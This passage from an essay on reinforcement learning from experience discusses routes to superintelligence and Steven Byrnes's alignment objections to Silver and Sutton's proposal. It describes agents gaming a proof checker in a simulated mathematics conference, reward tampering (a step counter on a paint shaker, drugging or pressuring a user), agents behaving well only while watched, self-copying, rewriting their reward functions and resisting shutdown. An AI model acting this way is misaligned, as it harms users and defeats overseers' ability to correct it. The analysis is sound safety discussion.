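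Real-world feedback is also slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If each trial took a month, a single agent would need about 400,000 years to complete that many. A million copies could finish in five months if they pooled what they learned, and *From AGI to ASI* lists such sharing among the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence. This approach might suit a health assistant with a million users, but it would not suit drug development, where each trial needs its own patients, or economic policy, where a country has only one economy to experiment on.

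An agent that learns for years also has to remember. When a neural network learns something new, the changes to its weights can erase older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton calls it "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that he, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. The algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units, which keeps a network able to learn new things over long periods. Retaining old skills is a separate problem, so the cure for forgetting is still more of an aim than a result.

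### Other routes to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* sets a high standard for superintelligence. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so at least ten times faster. The report describes four routes from human-level AI to this point, which could all operate at once:

- scaling up computing power, models and data;
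- a new paradigm, such as pretraining by RL;
- large groups of AI agents that are collectively superhuman;
- AI that improves AI, with each generation speeding up work on the next.

Tim Genewein, the report's first author, repeats these routes in *What comes after AGI?* (2026).

Learning from experience could help with any of these routes, but some might not need it to replace human data. The report estimates that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. After three years at that rate, developers could run a thousand times as many copies of a human-level system. A big enough organisation of copies might meet the standard even if no single copy were a genius. Superintelligence could therefore arrive by another route even if Silver and Sutton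 are right about the limits of individual models trained on human text.

All the routes depend on some way of telling whether a superhuman system is doing well. *From AGI to ASI* calls this the evaluation problem. Fixed tests soon become too easy, while open-ended goals such as scientific progress give feedback only rarely. Automatic checkers can also have bugs. In a 2026 experiment described in the report, a group of agents proved increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that it could rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The reward came from a proof checker, which is about as reliable a source as Silver and Sutton's proposal could use, yet agents could still get it by cheating.

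### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that RL agents will probably be the most powerful AI systems, but argues that nobody knows how to give them good goals.

Byrnes's first complaint is about the reward. Even with its corrected weights, the fitness assistant could strap the step counter to a paint shaker. With 100,000 recorded steps and eight hours of sleep, the reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 = 1.9, almost twice the reward for a day without cheating. If the user notices and the outer process removes steps from the formula, the assistant can still raise recorded sleep by drugging the user. If the reward is user satisfaction, the assistant can raise it by pressuring the user into giving good reports. Byrnes compares the possible rewards to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions, where a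 clever method of choosing doesn't help if every choice is dangerous.

His second objection is that the agent may not pursue the reward anyway. A planning agent judges new plans with its learned value function, which is accurate only for the kinds of situation the agent has met. The CoinRun agent's preference for running right was harmless until someone moved the coin. Training can correct a bad judgement after the agent has acted on it, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function.

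RL researchers normally deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working and producing impressive, profitable systems until agents plan well enough to treat being switched off as one more obstacle. An agent with the wrong goal would then have a reason to behave well while people were watching.

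When a reader raised the cheating of models such as o3, Byrnes called it a minor problem that companies would soon fix by the usual method. Gray Swan's figures from December 2026 support his prediction only for some developers, since a few models still cheated more than half the time. The prediction was about systems that developers can still switch off and retrain, so it doesn't test his warning about more capable ones.

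Byrnes also thinks that human data makes today's models safer. A language model picks up kindness and respect for norms by imitating people who have them. An agent that learns only from experience can observe people queuing for ice cream and learn what queuing achieves without gaining any wish to be fair. He argues that people have such wishes because the brain's reward system favours them, and that nobody knows how to write an equivalent for a machine. Without one, he expects an agent to cooperate only while it benefits from doing so. If he is right, Ineffable's plan to leave out human data would remove one of the few sources of decent behaviour that developers now have.

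Byrnes's argument is stronger as a challenge to Silver and Sutton than as a forecast that agents will almost certainly betray people. Silver and Sutton offer a sketch that fails on simple examples such as the step counter. But Byrnes's claim that every reward a network might learn is dangerous is a judgement based on examples, not a proof. How badly a particular agent behaves would depend on what it can do and what its training has taught it. Byrnes himself thinks that a good reward function probably exists.

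### Silver and Sutton's case for safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret. But they see three safety benefits in learning from experience.

One advantage of a learning agent over a fixed system is that it can adapt when equipment fails or a pandemic changes how people live. It can also change its behaviour if it notices that it is upsetting people. This helps with people's distress only if the agent's reward or goals give it a reason to care about the distress, and not merely to hide the signs of it.

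Another is that people can correct the reward gradually. If an agent told to make paperclips began using up too much of the world, people would complain, and its reward would be changed long before it used up everything. People similarly revise the goals they set for one another when someone exploits a loophole. The method should work well for mistakes that are slow and visible, like the exhausting exercise plan, but the sketch does not explain how to stop an agent that could foresee the correction and prevent it.

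The third is that physical experiments take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. *From AGI to ASI* also says that slow experiments could delay progress. This limit would matter least where simulators are good or the work is mostly software. It is also a reason to doubt the very rapid scientific discovery that Silver and Sutton hope for.

### Learning that continues after deployment

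Most of the trained agents in earlier examples stopped learning at some point. With continual learning, reward keeps changing the agent for as long as it runs. *From AGI to ASI* lists continual learning as a missing ability that researchers are now working to add, so language models may well gain it too.

Continued learning would correct some faults. A CoinRun agent that kept learning would start to lose reward when the coin moved, and with enough exploration it would learn to go after the coin.

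Other faults would become more likely. The robot that could bin rubbish or press its own reward button began with a 1 in 100,000 chance of pressing the button at each step, and the chance drifted down as binning rubbish earned reward. The probability that it has still not pressed the button after T steps is approximately

100,000 / (100,000 + T)

The chance that the robot has not yet pressed the button is 91% after 10,000 steps, the length of the original training. It falls to 9% after a million steps and 1% after ten million. Since a single press is enough to form the habit, a robot that never stops learning will almost certainly form it, unless someone blocks the button or the robot learns to avoid it.

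A robot that understood the button might well avoid it, but this has its own risk. Byrnes points out that some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, to make their rewards fit the goals they already have. An agent that expected future rewards to change its goals could likewise protect its current ones by altering its reward function or influencing what its users report. People would then lose the ability to correct it through reward, even if it never wanted reward for its own sake.

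Continual learning also removes one of the exceptions to Cohen's argument, the agent that knows it will receive no more rewards. A deployed agent that is still learning has a reward signal to protect, perhaps for years, and may have access to the internet, money and people during that time. A reward-seeker would also know that its training was continuing.

Safety testing also becomes harder. A developer who tests a model and releases it frozen knows that the weights in use are the ones that passed. If a million copies each continue learning from a different user, the developer has to keep testing them and decide which copies' lessons to share with the rest.
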